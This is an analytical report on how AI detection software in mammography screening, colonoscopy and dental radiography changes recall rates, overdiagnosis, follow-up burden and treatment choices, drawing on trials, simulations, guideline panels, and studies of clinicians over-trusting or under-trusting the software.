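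In the Capital Region's screening programme, a more sensitive system was accompanied by about a third fewer false alarms, although lowering the alert threshold normally produces more. One likely reason is that a single radiologist now read two-thirds of the examinations, which gave low-risk women one fewer chance of a mistaken recall. Human judgement still mattered a great deal. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, by the programme's head (Vejborg, 2026), describes an earlier simulation on 114,421 past examinations. False positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825 when the AI software was the only reader and its sensitivity was matched to the radiologists'.

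The fall in recalls also looks smaller against a longer record. In Vejborg's figures, the recall rate was 2.5% in the round that ended in 2020, so the 3.09% just before AI was unusually high, and the software may have done little more than bring the rate back to normal. The rate also depended on how the programme used the scores. In May 2022 the programme raised the maximum score at which one radiologist's reading was enough, and the recall rate fell from 2.72% to 2.29%.

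The women in the AI period had also gone longer since their last screen, a median of 993 days compared with 845, which gave cancers more time to grow. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise in detection, because among women screened after a gap of about 28 to 32 months, the cancer detection rate was 0.64% before AI and 0.96% with it.

The three programmes can be compared per 1,000 women, with the figure before the arrow showing screening without AI and the figure after it showing screening with AI:

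| Programme | Recalls | Cancers found | In situ cancers found | In situ share of the extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, randomised | 19.4 → 20.9 | 5.0 → 6.4 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 30% |
| Germany, adjusted | 38.3 → 37.4 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 0.8 → 1.4 | about 60% |
| Denmark, before and after | 30.9 → 24.6 | 7.0 → 8.2 | 1.1 → 1.7 | 49% |

In *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives*, a 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Lauritzen said that more research was needed to ensure that overdiagnosis does not increase. In Lauritzen's follow-up of 270,974 women, sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, and the interval cancer ratio, the share of cancers that appeared between screens, fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. These are the same result expressed in two ways, because the two percentages always add up to 100%.

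Before AI, screening found 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women, or 69.7% of the total, so about 2.8 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screens. With AI, screening found 7.8 per 1,000, or 73.3% of the total, and the interval cancer rate was again about 2.8. The share found at screening rose because radiologists found more cancers there, while the interval cancer rate stayed about the same. If the longer wait between screens left more cancers for radiologists to miss, the unchanged interval cancer rate could hide some benefit from AI. The cancers found with AI also included a higher share of luminal A tumours.

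### Evidence from 2026 and the value of a second round

MASAI remains the main randomised evidence. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, it is the only randomised trial to have shown an increase in cancer detection, and it tested one AI system in one country.

A British study published in 2026 tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from the National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the software detected 25% of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screens. This is encouraging, but detecting a cancer in an old image is easier than preventing an interval cancer in practice, where a radiologist has to act on what the software marks. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in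 which 45% of interval cancers were in Transpara's top risk group, yet interval cancers in the MASAI trial fell by only 12%.

When the British researchers ran Google's software at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, its scores shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the alert threshold. A screening service that skipped this step could unintentionally change how many cancers it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

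Another screening round could show how many of MASAI's extra cancers would otherwise have been found later. Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, lists three analyses from the trial, none covering a second round. Lång and colleagues suggested that the excess might shrink in later rounds, because a more sensitive method finds a backlog the first time radiologists use it, but the excess would also shrink if the backlog consisted of harmless cancers. A better sign of benefit would be fewer invasive cancers, especially large ones, at the next screen in women who had AI the first time.

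The next round has to use the same method for both groups, and the choice of method affects whether overdiagnosis can be measured. Suppose that 40 of the 65 extra cancers were ones the next screen would have found anyway, and 25 were harmless. If radiologists read the next mammograms without AI, they should find about 40 more cancers in the group that first had standard reading than in the AI group, and most of the remaining gap of 25 would be overdiagnosis. If they used AI, they would also find many of the harmless cancers in the standard-reading group, and the gap could close completely even though 25 women had been overdiagnosed. Older mammography trials lost evidence of overdiagnosis in the same way when they offered screening to the comparison group. Lång told Lund University that many Swedish regions had already started using AI in screening.

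## AI in colonoscopy and repeat procedures for small polyps

The extra findings from AI in colonoscopy are mostly tiny polyps. Their main effect is to bring more patients back early for another examination, whereas an extra finding in breast screening can mean a cancer diagnosis.

### From a box on the screen to a return date

The endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while examining the lining. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist ignores boxes with no polyp in them and removes most of the real polyps, which a pathologist then examines. The doctor uses the pathologist's report and a guideline to set the date of the next colonoscopy, a follow-up known as surveillance.

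Mori, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Colonoscopy Surveillance After Polyp Removal*, pooled nine randomised trials with 5,796 patients and applied the American and European guidelines to the results. They simplified the rules slightly:

| Adenomas found | Next colonoscopy, American rules | Next colonoscopy, European rules | Patients, without AI | Patients, with AI |
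|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one or two non-advanced | 10 years | 10 years | 91.6% | 88.6% |
| Three or four non-advanced | 3 years | 10 years | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Five or more, or any advanced | 3 years | 3 years | 6.1% | 7.4% |

Suppose a patient has four adenomas, each three millimetres across. Under the full American guidelines, an endoscopist who finds two of them recommends another colonoscopy in seven to ten years, and one who finds all four recommends it in three to five. By helping endoscopists find more small adenomas, AI software can lead to early repeat colonoscopies for milder disease, even though the guidelines haven't changed.

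With AI, the share of patients due back in three years rose from 8.4% to 11.3% under American rules and from 6.1% to 7.4% under European rules. More than half of the American increase came from patients with three or four non-advanced adenomas, whom European doctors treat like patients with none. Mori and colleagues think overdiagnosis is most likely in this group, because recent studies of later cancers have tended to find no extra risk in it. They also estimate that the additional follow-up would cost about $60 per American screening examination, three times the cost of the software, before any savings from preventing cancer.

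An earlier repeat colonoscopy probably helps some of the other patients. People with five or more adenomas, or an advanced one, are nearly twice as likely to develop bowel cancer as people with no adenomas. An endoscopist who overlooks some of these adenomas may wrongly tell the patient to wait ten years.

Guideline writers can reduce the extra follow-up without changing the software, by lengthening the intervals between colonoscopies. Seth Gross, an author of the pooled analysis, said in an interview carried by The Hospitalist that recent guidelines had lengthened some intervals, which might offset the effect of AI. The American Gastroenterological Association wants experts to reassess the intervals as detection rises.

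### What the extra polyps are

Four Danish hospitals alternated between two weeks with detection software and two weeks without it. In the resulting quasi-randomised trial of 795 patients, Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, counted the adenomas by size:

| Adenoma size | With AI (399 patients) | Without AI (395 patients) |
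|---|---|---|
| 5 mm or less | 413 | 323 |
| 6 to 9 mm | 63 | 54 |
| 10 mm or more | 63 | 61 |

Of the 101 extra adenomas, 90 were diminutive and two were large. The groups, formed by alternating weeks with and without AI, were not perfectly matched. More patients in the AI weeks had come for follow-up after earlier polyps (22% against 14%), and such patients may grow more polyps. But among people who came for screening after a positive stool test, 160 in each group, endoscopists found adenomas in 74.4% with the software and 58.1% without it.

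Lagström and colleagues also reported that the software did not lead to unnecessary removals, based on the share of patients who had a harmless type of polyp removed and no adenoma (15.1% with AI and 17.1% without it). That measure leaves out patients who had both. In total, doctors removed 233 polyps that were not adenomas in the AI group, about a quarter more than the 184 in the other group.

In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested the software in a Taiwanese trial at four hospitals whose doctors were already good at finding adenomas. Nearly two-thirds of the 1,356 participants had tested positive for traces of blood in the stool. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 58.5% of patients with the software and 53.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The average number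 of adenomas found per patient was 1.41 with the software and 1.20 without it, and diminutive adenomas made up 0.16 of the 0.21 increase. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

Under American rules, those few extra tiny polyps were enough to change the follow-up. Doctors would recall 10.4% of the AI group in three to five years, compared with 7.2% of the other group. Among people with a positive stool test, the shares were 13.2% and 7.3%. But under European rules, the share due back in three years was almost the same with the software (18.4%) as without it (17.9%).

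Larger collections of trials show a small gain in more serious findings. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues), a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), draws on a review of 44 trials. In that review, endoscopists found an advanced adenoma or a comparable growth of another type in 12.7% of patients with AI and 11.5% without it. Two trials in people with positive stool tests found no such gain, according to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026). Some trials found no extra adenomas of any kind. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced endoscopists in Europe and Canada found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it.

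### The adenoma detection rate

Endoscopists vary widely in how many adenomas they find. Professional societies therefore judge them by the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one. According to Hsu and colleagues, the benchmark for good practice is at least 35%.

The adenoma detection rate matters because it has predicted patients' later risk of cancer. Hsu and colleagues cite studies in which each additional percentage point was associated with a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing before the next scheduled colonoscopy. In the trials behind the ESGE statement, AI software raised the rate from 37% to 45%. If the same relationship held, that eight-point rise would prevent about a fifth of these cancers. Supporters of the software can also cite six studies in which the share of adenomas that endoscopists missed fell from 35% to 16% with AI.

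The link between higher detection rates and lower cancer risk may not hold when AI raises those rates. Clinical experts quoted in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), NICE's guidance for England's health service, noted that the studies behind the link predate AI. Doctors who improved their rates then probably did so through better technique, which let them see more of the bowel, whereas AI can only mark polyps that the camera shows.

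Suppose 10 of every 100 patients have a large adenoma and 40 others have only tiny ones. A careful endoscopist finds 9 of the large adenomas and detects tiny ones in 36 patients, for a detection rate of 45%. A hurried endoscopist finds 7 large adenomas and detects tiny ones in 23 patients, for a rate of 30%. If software helps the hurried endoscopist detect tiny adenomas in 38 patients but reveals no more large ones, that endoscopist's rate also rises to 45%, but three patients still have an undetected large adenoma, compared with one of the careful endoscopist's patients.

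Real software probably does a little better than this, given the small gain in advanced findings across the trials. But the example shows how the adenoma detection rate can rise without much of the protection that a higher rate used to indicate. The rate also includes each patient with an adenoma only once, so an endoscopist who has found a tiny one can't raise it by looking harder for a large one. NICE's committee wants researchers to report detection separately by polyp size and type.

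Mori and colleagues raise the possibility that above a certain detection rate, finding more adenomas prevents no more cancer. Hsu and colleagues cite a study of stool-test screening in which patients' cancer risk did not differ significantly among the three groups of endoscopists with the highest detection rates. If there is such a threshold, software would help most where doctors currently find few adenomas. In the Taiwanese trial, software raised the detection rate from 47.9% to 58.0% among endoscopists who had done fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies.

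### Eleven fewer cancers and 635 more people in follow-up

No trial has followed enough patients for long enough to count the cancers prevented, so researchers have estimated them with a computer simulation. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*, simulated groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years. Bretthauer and colleagues give these results for people screened by colonoscopy, per 10,000:

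| Over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Bowel cancer deaths | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer | 10 fewer to 18 more |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more | 582 to 688 more |
| Bleeding after colonoscopy | 19 | 20 | 1 more | 9 fewer to 11 more |

About 58 more people would be in follow-up for each cancer avoided (635 divided by 11), and about 318 for each death avoided (635 divided by 2). Some of them may need more than one colonoscopy in ten years, so each cancer avoided would involve at least 58 extra procedures. At the favourable end of the range, with 35 fewer cancers, about 18 more people would be in follow-up for each cancer avoided, and at the other end the software would prevent no cancers.

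The range for follow-up is much narrower than the range for cancer because randomised trials measured how many more adenomas doctors find with the software, and guidelines largely determine how many extra patients then need to return. To estimate cancers, Hassan and colleagues had to assume that detection rates predict cancer in the same way with the software as without it, which is disputed. They also assumed that everyone attends screening and follow-up.

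The ratio also depends on why people have a colonoscopy. For people screened with a stool test every other year, who have a colonoscopy only if the test is positive, Hassan and colleagues estimated 5 fewer cancers and 82 more people in follow-up per 10,000, or about 16 per cancer avoided. More than half of these people need follow-up even without AI, so AI can add fewer.

An expert cited in the NICE guidance said that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancer, which allows a rough check on the estimate of 11 cancers prevented. In the trials, software raised the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy from 0.65 to 0.87, or 2,200 more per 10,000 patients. If nearly all of these are tiny and 0.1% become cancer, removing them prevents about two cancers. This may be too low, because adenomas are probably riskier than small polyps overall. Removing advanced adenomas would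 have to prevent the other nine. The trials suggest that software finds about 100 more of these per 10,000 patients, with a plausible range from 100 fewer to 200 more. The cancer estimate therefore depends heavily on a gain in advanced adenomas that the trials have not clearly established.

Other simulations give very different results. Mori and colleagues describe an earlier one in which AI added 583 follow-up colonoscopies per 100,000 people over ten years, less than a tenth of the later estimate. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review, summarises a 2023 American model in which AI led to 79 fewer cancers and 34 fewer deaths per 10,000 people. That model followed people from screening at 45 until death, which gives small adenomas far longer to turn into cancer than ten years does. It also assumed that people with small adenomas would have their next colonoscopy after seven years.

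### Three panels, one body of evidence

In the spring of 2025, three expert panels published guidance on detection software, using much the same trials and the same simulation:

| Panel | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ panel | Weakly against routine use | Small, uncertain benefit and a likely burden on many patients |
| AGA | No recommendation | Benefits and burdens too close, and the evidence too uncertain |
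| ESGE | Weakly in favour, by 13 votes to 6 | Possible reduction in cancer and deaths |

A weak recommendation means that benefits and harms are closely balanced or the evidence is poor, so patients and doctors could reasonably choose either way. In *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), the BMJ's 21-member panel, which included three patient partners, considered the choice facing an individual patient. The ESGE drew its panel from its own members and barred those with financial interests in the software from voting.

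ESGE voters chose between two prepared statements that both described the benefits as uncertain. The statement against the software gave more weight to avoiding repeat colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis, while the one in favour emphasised the chance of avoiding cancer and death. If four of the 13 supporters had voted the other way, the society would have recommended against the software.

A patient who accepts the software has about a 1 in 16 chance of a repeat colonoscopy they wouldn't otherwise need, in return for about a 1 in 900 chance of avoiding bowel cancer over the next ten years. Someone who dreads cancer and doesn't much mind colonoscopies might accept that, while someone who found the last bowel preparation miserable might not. The panels also differed over how much to discount the 1 in 900 figure because it comes from a simulation, whereas the increase in follow-up is almost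 certain.

The ESGE statements made contradictory claims about what most well-informed patients would want. According to Bretthauer and colleagues, the BMJ panel found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about this software, so both panels had to infer them. Researchers could test these preferences directly by showing patients the two probabilities and asking them to choose.

*AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan and colleagues, 2025) also covers effects on the health system, listing cost and resource use alongside the burden of more frequent follow-up. An extra colonoscopy takes up an appointment that another patient might need more, which matters less to a panel considering one patient at a time. The AGA tells doctors they needn't feel obliged to use the software but encourages them to start as it improves. Larry Kim,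 the AGA's president-elect, was not involved in the guideline. He told GI & Hepatology News, in an article that The Hospitalist (2025) also carried, that "underlying values are critical" when evidence of benefit is uncertain.

In March 2026, NICE allowed England's health service to use six AI products for detecting polyps for four years while their makers collect evidence on detection by polyp size, later cancers and changes in patient management. In the economic model behind the decision, each product had roughly an even chance of being good value. The model left out the follow-up that several small polyps can trigger, so the true chance may be lower. The permission does not cover software that helps doctors decide which polyps are harmless enough to leave in place.

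*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer Through AI-Enhanced Liquid Biopsy, Endoscopy*, a 2026 review, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths. A trial would need about 100,000 people in each group, followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000. The 48 trials combined in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* had 38,986 patients in total.

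## How dentists' treatment decisions change when software marks lesions

A dentist who sees decay marked on an X-ray has time to choose a treatment or wait, unlike an endoscopist who finds a polyp. In two randomised trials, dentists said what they would do with and without software. With it, they chose to drill more often in one trial and were slightly more cautious in the other.

### More decay found and more teeth drilled

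Sarah Mertens and colleagues at Charité, Berlin's university hospital, published the trial on tooth decay in 2021. They recruited 22 dentists from the hospital and private practices in the city, and gave each one 20 bitewing X-rays from a pool of 140. Before each X-ray, the dentist drew a slip of paper to determine whether to use the software, dentalXrai Pro, which colours in suspected decay. Ten slips assigned the software and ten did not. Arsiwala-Scheppach, Castner and colleagues, who tracked the dentists' eyes during the trial, report in *Impact of artificial intelligence on dentists' gaze during caries detection* (2023) that the dentists looked at the plain X-ray first, with or without the software. When using the software, they could then switch the colours on and off. The dentists told an assistant which surfaces they thought were decayed and how they would treat them.

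Measured against the marks of a panel of experts, the dentists found 72% of the lesions on their own and 81% with the software. Specificity did not change significantly. The gain came from enamel lesions, and the dentists were not significantly better at finding deeper decay. Their treatment choices also shifted, according to DrBicuspid's *AI system improves dentists' ability to detect caries* (2021):

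| Depth of decay and treatment chosen | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Enamel, non-invasive | 32% | 36% |
| Enamel, invasive | 17% | 24% |
| Early dentin, invasive | 55% | 66% |

For every 100 enamel lesions, dentists using the software would have given fluoride or similar care to 4 more and drilled 7 more than without it. Enamel lesions can often be halted without drilling, so most of the added treatment would have been the wrong kind.

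The dentists were already drilling many enamel lesions before the software was involved. For comparison, three experienced dental radiologists in Amsterdam set the reference standard for *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* (Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues, 2026) by agreeing on the best treatment for 96 enamel lesions. They recommended a filling for only 2 and monitoring for nearly all the rest.

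With the software, the Berlin dentists were not significantly better at noticing early dentin lesions, yet they chose to drill 11 more in every 100. Part of the increase could come from an improvement in detection that the trial was too small to confirm. The dentists also seem to have treated more aggressively the lesions they would have found anyway, perhaps because the software's coloured patch made a doubtful shadow look definite.

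Dentists disagree about whether that extra drilling was overtreatment. The Amsterdam radiologists chose a filling for 35 of 52 outer-dentin lesions (67%), almost exactly the rate of the Berlin dentists using the software. By that standard, the software moved the dentists towards good practice. But Schwendicke and colleagues, a group that includes members of the Berlin trial team, assume that decay in the outer dentin has usually not broken the tooth surface and that liquid resin can treat it.

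The trial was also limited because the dentists saw images without patients. In a clinic they could look in the mouth, compare the image with last year's X-ray, and ask how often the patient gets decay, which might have led them to skip some fillings or add others. The 22 dentists were younger than the average German dentist and mostly worked in a city, and all the X-rays came from one hospital. Falk Schwendicke, the senior researcher, co-founded the company that makes the software. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues state that the company had no part in the study, and the finding that its product led to more drilling was not good publicity for it.

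### What the extra drilling costs

Schwendicke's group had already calculated in 2020 how much the treatment decision would matter, using a computer simulation that followed the back teeth of German 12-year-olds for life. The simulated dentists took bitewings every two years. Without the software, they found 24% of lesions in the inner enamel and 36% of those in the outer dentin, figures taken from a review of earlier studies. With it, they found 68% of both, but they also wrongly marked 14% of sound surfaces, up from 3% to 6%.

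In the main version of the simulation, dentists soaked every early lesion they found with resin. The group then ran it again with dentists drilling and filling every lesion, however shallow. In a later study, Schwendicke, Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of AI for caries detection*, replaced these assumptions with the accuracy and the treatment choices that they had recorded in a randomised trial of dentalXrai Pro:

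| Simulation | Years the tooth lasts, with software | Years, without | Lifetime cost per tooth, with software | Cost, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From age 12, early lesions treated with resin | 64 | 62 | €298 | €322 |
| From age 12, every lesion drilled | 56 | 62 | €468 | €321 |
| From age 31, treatment as dentists chose it in the trial | 49 | 49 | €330 | €330 |

When dentists treated the marked lesions with resin, using the software saved money and kept teeth in the mouth about two years longer. When they drilled instead, patients lost their teeth six years earlier than they would have without the software and paid almost €150 more per tooth.

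In the simulation, fillings caused the damage because they wear out. Each year 1.6% of them failed, so more than half of those placed at age 12 would fail within 50 years. A quarter of the failures led to root canal treatment and a tenth to extraction. Drilling any lesion exposed the tooth to these risks, even if the lesion would have stayed shallow.

For dentists working without software, results were almost the same whichever treatment they used, at 62 years and about €320. They missed most early lesions, so even those who would drill any they found drilled few, which protected their patients from poor treatment.

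With the software, a tooth lasts 64 years if dentists drill no early lesions and 56 if they drill them all, compared with 62 years without the software. If the life of a tooth falls in proportion to the share of early lesions drilled, drilling roughly a quarter of them cancels the benefit. The Berlin dentists who used the software chose to drill 24% of enamel lesions and 66% of early dentin lesions. This is consistent with the 2022 study, in which the software's advantage had disappeared, with 41% of simulations favouring the software and 43% favouring working without it.

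The 2020 model probably overstated the software's benefit. It used the accuracy of the software alone, as if dentists would act on every mark, instead of the accuracy of dentists using it. The gain in the Berlin trial was much smaller, because dentists there found 72% of lesions unaided. The model also valued a crowned tooth as highly as an untouched one, so it counted an unnecessary filling as harmful only if the filling eventually cost money or led to the loss of the tooth. Both studies still support the 2020 conclusion by Schwendicke and colleagues that the software is worth having only if dentists who find early lesions with it manage them without drilling.

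### A trial in which dentists became more cautious

In 2025, Pul, Tichy and colleagues, again including Schwendicke, published *Impact of artificial intelligence assistance on diagnosing periapical radiolucencies*, a trial of a later version of the same software. They studied dark areas around the tips of tooth roots, which are often a sign of infection that has spread from inside the tooth. The usual treatment is a root canal. Thirty dentists, half in Germany and half in Turkey, each read 50 panoramic X-rays, which show both jaws in one image. The X-rays they read with the software were chosen at random.

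The reference standard was better than in most dental studies because every patient had also had a three-dimensional scan within a week of the X-ray. Two experts used the scans to decide which teeth were affected, and identified 106 of the 1,251.

The software barely changed how much disease the dentists found. They identified about 46% of the affected teeth with or without it, partly because some lesions that show up on a three-dimensional scan are invisible on a flat X-ray. The false alarms, however, fell by more than half:

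| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Teeth read | 18,877 | 18,623 |
| Called abnormal | 1,450 | 1,095 |
| Correctly | 704 | 750 |
| Wrongly | 746 | 345 |

When dentists worked without the software, slightly under half of the teeth they called abnormal were diseased, compared with more than two-thirds when they used it.

Treatment decisions changed less. Dentists recommended a root canal or other invasive treatment in 29.0% of cases without the software and 26.8% with it. They chose to wait in 20.7% of cases without it and 23.0% with it. In about half of cases, with or without the software, they wanted another test first. Pul and colleagues describe a shift towards more conservative treatment, but the difference in the main comparison could easily be due to chance, and the result of a more detailed analysis that allowed for differences between dentists fell just short of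 statistical significance.

Those percentages probably understate the effect on patients. They seem to refer only to teeth that the dentists had called abnormal, since nobody would recommend invasive treatment for 29% of all teeth. If so, the number of invasive recommendations fell by 30%, from about 420 to about 290. Around four-fifths of that fall came from calling fewer teeth abnormal, which means the effective disease threshold rose rather than fell. The rest came from treating the remaining abnormal teeth a little more cautiously.

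The trial shares some of the Berlin trial's weaknesses. The dentists knew they were in a study and treated no patients in it. The X-rays came from people who had needed a three-dimensional scan and so were probably more likely than ordinary patients to have disease. Schwendicke's stake in the company is also a greater concern here, because the result favours its product.

### Why the two trials disagree

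Pul and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the task. They argue that software for tooth decay tends to make dentists find more problems, whereas their software made dentists find fewer, and a dentist who no longer sees a problem has no reason to treat it. They add that decay prompts dentists to intervene because it progresses, while the course of a dark area at a root tip is less predictable. The choices also differed. In their study, dentists who doubted a shadow at a root tip could ask for another scan, and about half did, while the Berlin trial offered only kinds of treatment or no treatment.

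The kind of lesion can't be the whole explanation, though. The Amsterdam study also tested decay between the teeth, with another later version of dentalXrai Pro, and its dentists found less decay with the software. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues asked six students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists to judge 369 tooth surfaces without the software and then, at least four weeks later, with it. The general dentists' sensitivity fell from 72% to 64% and their specificity rose from 92% to 97%. On average, each found about 12 fewer of the 152 decayed surfaces and wrongly marked about 11 fewer of the 217 sound ones. The radiologists' results changed in the same direction, while the students' sensitivity barely moved.

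On its own, the software marked only 55% of the decayed surfaces and 1% of the sound ones, so it was stricter than any of the three groups. It had few lesions to add to those the dentists had already found, and it left many doubtful ones unmarked. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues conclude that the readers shifted towards the software's pattern of marking. If dentists generally do this, software that marks more freely than they do will increase the number of lesions they report, and stricter software will reduce it. A company could then change how many teeth dentists fill by adjusting the alert setting.

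This fits the Berlin trial, assuming that the early version of the software marked decay freely, as an earlier model from the same group, trained on labels made by the union rule, certainly did. It fits the trial by Pul and colleagues less well. In an earlier test on different X-rays, the software had a specificity of 87% for dark areas at the root tip, compared with 95.7% for dentists working alone. If it marked that many healthy teeth in the trial, the dentists must have rejected most of the false marks and also dropped some of their own suspected lesions that the software hadn't marked. Or the software may have marked fewer healthy teeth on the trial's X-rays. Dentists could also choose between a standard and a high-sensitivity mode, so some may have used a stricter setting than others.

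The Amsterdam study is too weak to settle the question. Every reader worked without the software first, so if they read more or less carefully the second time, the difference would look like an effect of the software. Each group had six people, so the drop in the dentists' sensitivity could be due to chance.

The software's effect must also depend on how readily dentists already drill the lesions they find. If the Berlin dentists had drilled enamel lesions as rarely as the Amsterdam radiologists recommended, about 2 in 100, and had kept to that habit, software that revealed every enamel lesion would have led to no more than 2 fillings per 100 lesions. The dentists actually drilled 17 in 100 before they had any help, so each extra lesion they noticed was far more likely to end in a filling. No trial has compared dentists who drill early with dentists who wait. Mertens and colleagues called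 for research into why the software affects some dentists differently from others.

How strict the software is compared with the dentist probably determines, for the most part, whether the number of findings goes up or down, and the dentist's habits probably determine what happens to any added findings. Neither factor explains the extra drilling of early dentin lesions in Berlin, which the dentists were already finding.

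### Trusting the software too much

One possible reason is that the dentists gave the marks too much weight. Automation bias, or over-reliance, is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite contrary evidence. It can lead a clinician to treat a healthy tooth because the software marked it, or to dismiss a diseased one because the software did not mark it.

The clearest measurement of how AI suggestions affect clinicians' readings comes from mammography. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced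 radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

The experiment shows that even experts will often follow bad advice from a source they have started to trust. However, an error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a commercial product, and a radiologist who had used a system for months might learn when to doubt it.

Less experienced dentists may be similarly vulnerable. In *AI recommendations can degrade dental diagnostic accuracy*, Yesil (2026) reports on a randomised trial published in BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making. Sixty dental faculty members and 62 students looked for bone loss at the point where a molar's roots divide. Some had no help, some saw marks on the X-ray, and some read the software's advice as text. Accuracy was 87.8% without help, 84.0% with marks and 84.4% with text, and those differences could be due to chance. On certain difficult teeth, students who saw marks were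 significantly more likely to agree with the software when it was wrong. Yesil presents this as evidence that software can degrade dentists' judgement, but that overstates the results, because a difference on only certain teeth is weaker evidence than a fall in overall accuracy.

Experienced dentists don't reliably find more disease with the software. In the trial by Pul and colleagues, the 17 dentists with up to ten years of experience found more with it (their sensitivity rose from 44% to 49%), while the seven with more than 15 years found less (51% to 41%). The more experienced dentists may have withdrawn correct diagnoses when the software left a tooth unmarked. Pul and colleagues suggest instead that the marks may have interfered with these dentists' intuition or reinforced errors they had already made. The group is too small to tell which explanation is right.

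Eye-tracking data from the Berlin trial suggest that the software changes how dentists look at an X-ray. Dentists without it moved their gaze more consistently from each tooth to its neighbour. Dentists with it jumped between the upper and lower jaw more often, and looked less often at teeth with no decay or fillings, a median of 25 times per image compared with 32. Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues regard this mostly as efficiency, because the dentists focused where there was something to see. Over-reliance would produce the same pattern, however, and the teeth that got less attention are the ones where a dentist would have to spot anything the software had missed.

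However, the trial gave the dentists some protection because they looked at the plain X-ray first and generally switched the software on only in the second half of their viewing time. Dentists would not get this independent first look in a practice where the marks appear as soon as the image opens.

Software can also make dentists more confident without making them more accurate. The readers in Amsterdam rated their confidence in every judgement. With the software, they were more confident both when they were right and when they were wrong, and the gap in confidence between right and wrong judgements narrowed for students and general dentists. A dentist who is more confident that a lesion is there is more likely to think that the probability of disease has passed the treatment threshold, so the software can lead to more treatment even when it adds no new findings.

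### Trusting it too little

Clinicians also ignore good advice. In *The Impact of Training Dental Students to Use an Artificial Intelligence–Based Platform*, Ramezanzade, Dascalu and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether drilling out a deep cavity will expose the nerve. The model scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Participants scored 0.59 on their own and 0.61 with the model's help, so they would have done better by copying its predictions.

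In the largest experiment on this question, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 professional radiologists from companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists saw some patients' chest X-rays alone, some with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. A panel of five specialists supplied the reference standard. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but on average their diagnoses improved only when they saw the clinical history, not when they saw the AI's estimates. Those estimates improved diagnoses when they were very confident and worsened them when they were uncertain.

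Agarwal and colleagues found two errors behind this. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough, given how accurate it was. If that had been the only error, the AI would still have helped a little in every kind of case. The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Counting the same evidence twice can lead a dentist to place a filling, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of surfaces like the one being examined are decayed, so the odds of decay are 1 to 9. The dentist sees a faint shadow that is four times as common on decayed surfaces as on sound ones, which raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. The software then marks the surface, and its marks are also four times as common on decayed surfaces.

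If the software had used separate evidence, its mark would raise the odds again to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if it marked the surface because of the same shadow, the probability is still 31%. In that case, a dentist whose threshold for drilling is 50% should leave the tooth alone, but will drill it if they treat the mark as an independent second opinion. In practice, the software's evidence usually overlaps partly with the dentist's.

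This might explain why the Berlin dentists chose to drill more early dentin lesions without finding significantly more of them. They looked at each X-ray before seeing the software's marks, and when a colour appeared over a shadow they had already noticed, they may have taken it as confirmation of decay. The trial did not record how likely they thought decay was, so nobody can check this.

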